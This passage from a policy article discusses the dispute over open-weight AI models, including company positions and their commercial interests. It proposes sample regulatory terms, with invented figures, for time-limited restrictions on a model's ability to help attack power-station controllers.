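The list of signatories has changed since July. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, a November 2026 opinion article, reports that 25 companies signed and that Google and OpenAI did not, but the published letter now names both, along with many others. Anthropic did not sign (Willison, 2026). In his reply, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

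Many of these positions match the commercial interests of the companies that hold them. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to theirs. These interests are a reason to check the companies' factual claims, but they do not show which claims are wrong.

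### Terms that both sides could accept

Some proposals combine openness with testing. The Manhattan Institute suggests protecting leading developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta has promised that an independent board will approve its safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. Under both arrangements, someone other than the developer's managers has to accept the result before a model is released, although Meta's is voluntary.

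A government could apply the same principle to a limit. Suppose a regulator wants to restrict a new model's ability to write attacks on the controllers in power stations. Its order could contain these terms, with invented figures:

- **Trigger:** the order applies because independent testers found that the model doubled the success rate of moderately skilled attackers, compared with the tools available on a fixed date.
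- **Expiry:** it ends after six months unless the regulator publishes new evidence for renewing it.
- **Early lifting:** it ends sooner if manufacturers have protected the controllers, or if an open-weight model does equally well in the same test.
- **Vetted access:** power companies and equipment makers get a decision within two days, or within hours during an attack.
- **Appeal:** the developer, or any user whom it refuses, can go to an independent panel that must rule within 14 days.

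This arrangement would give supporters of limits a restriction before anyone had attacked a power station, and give critics a narrow rule, a measured marginal risk and a default expiry date. Once an open model had caught up, the restriction would mostly inconvenience honest users. The regulator would then do better to lift it, even though that may look like surrender, and spend its effort on securing the power stations' controllers.

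The two sides would still disagree about who has to prove what. Under California's November proposals, companies would have to show that they comply with the state's standards, and a court could allow further development only if they did, as Wiblin explains. The July letter's signatories would wait for demonstrated harm. An expiry date allows a compromise in which the developer has to provide test results before release, and the regulator has to justify every renewal.

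An expiry date works less well for a limit on publishing a model's weights, because if the order lapses too early and the weights are published, the regulator cannot undo the release. For abilities that could cause irreversible harm, the order should require a new test before publication, even after the other restrictions have ended.
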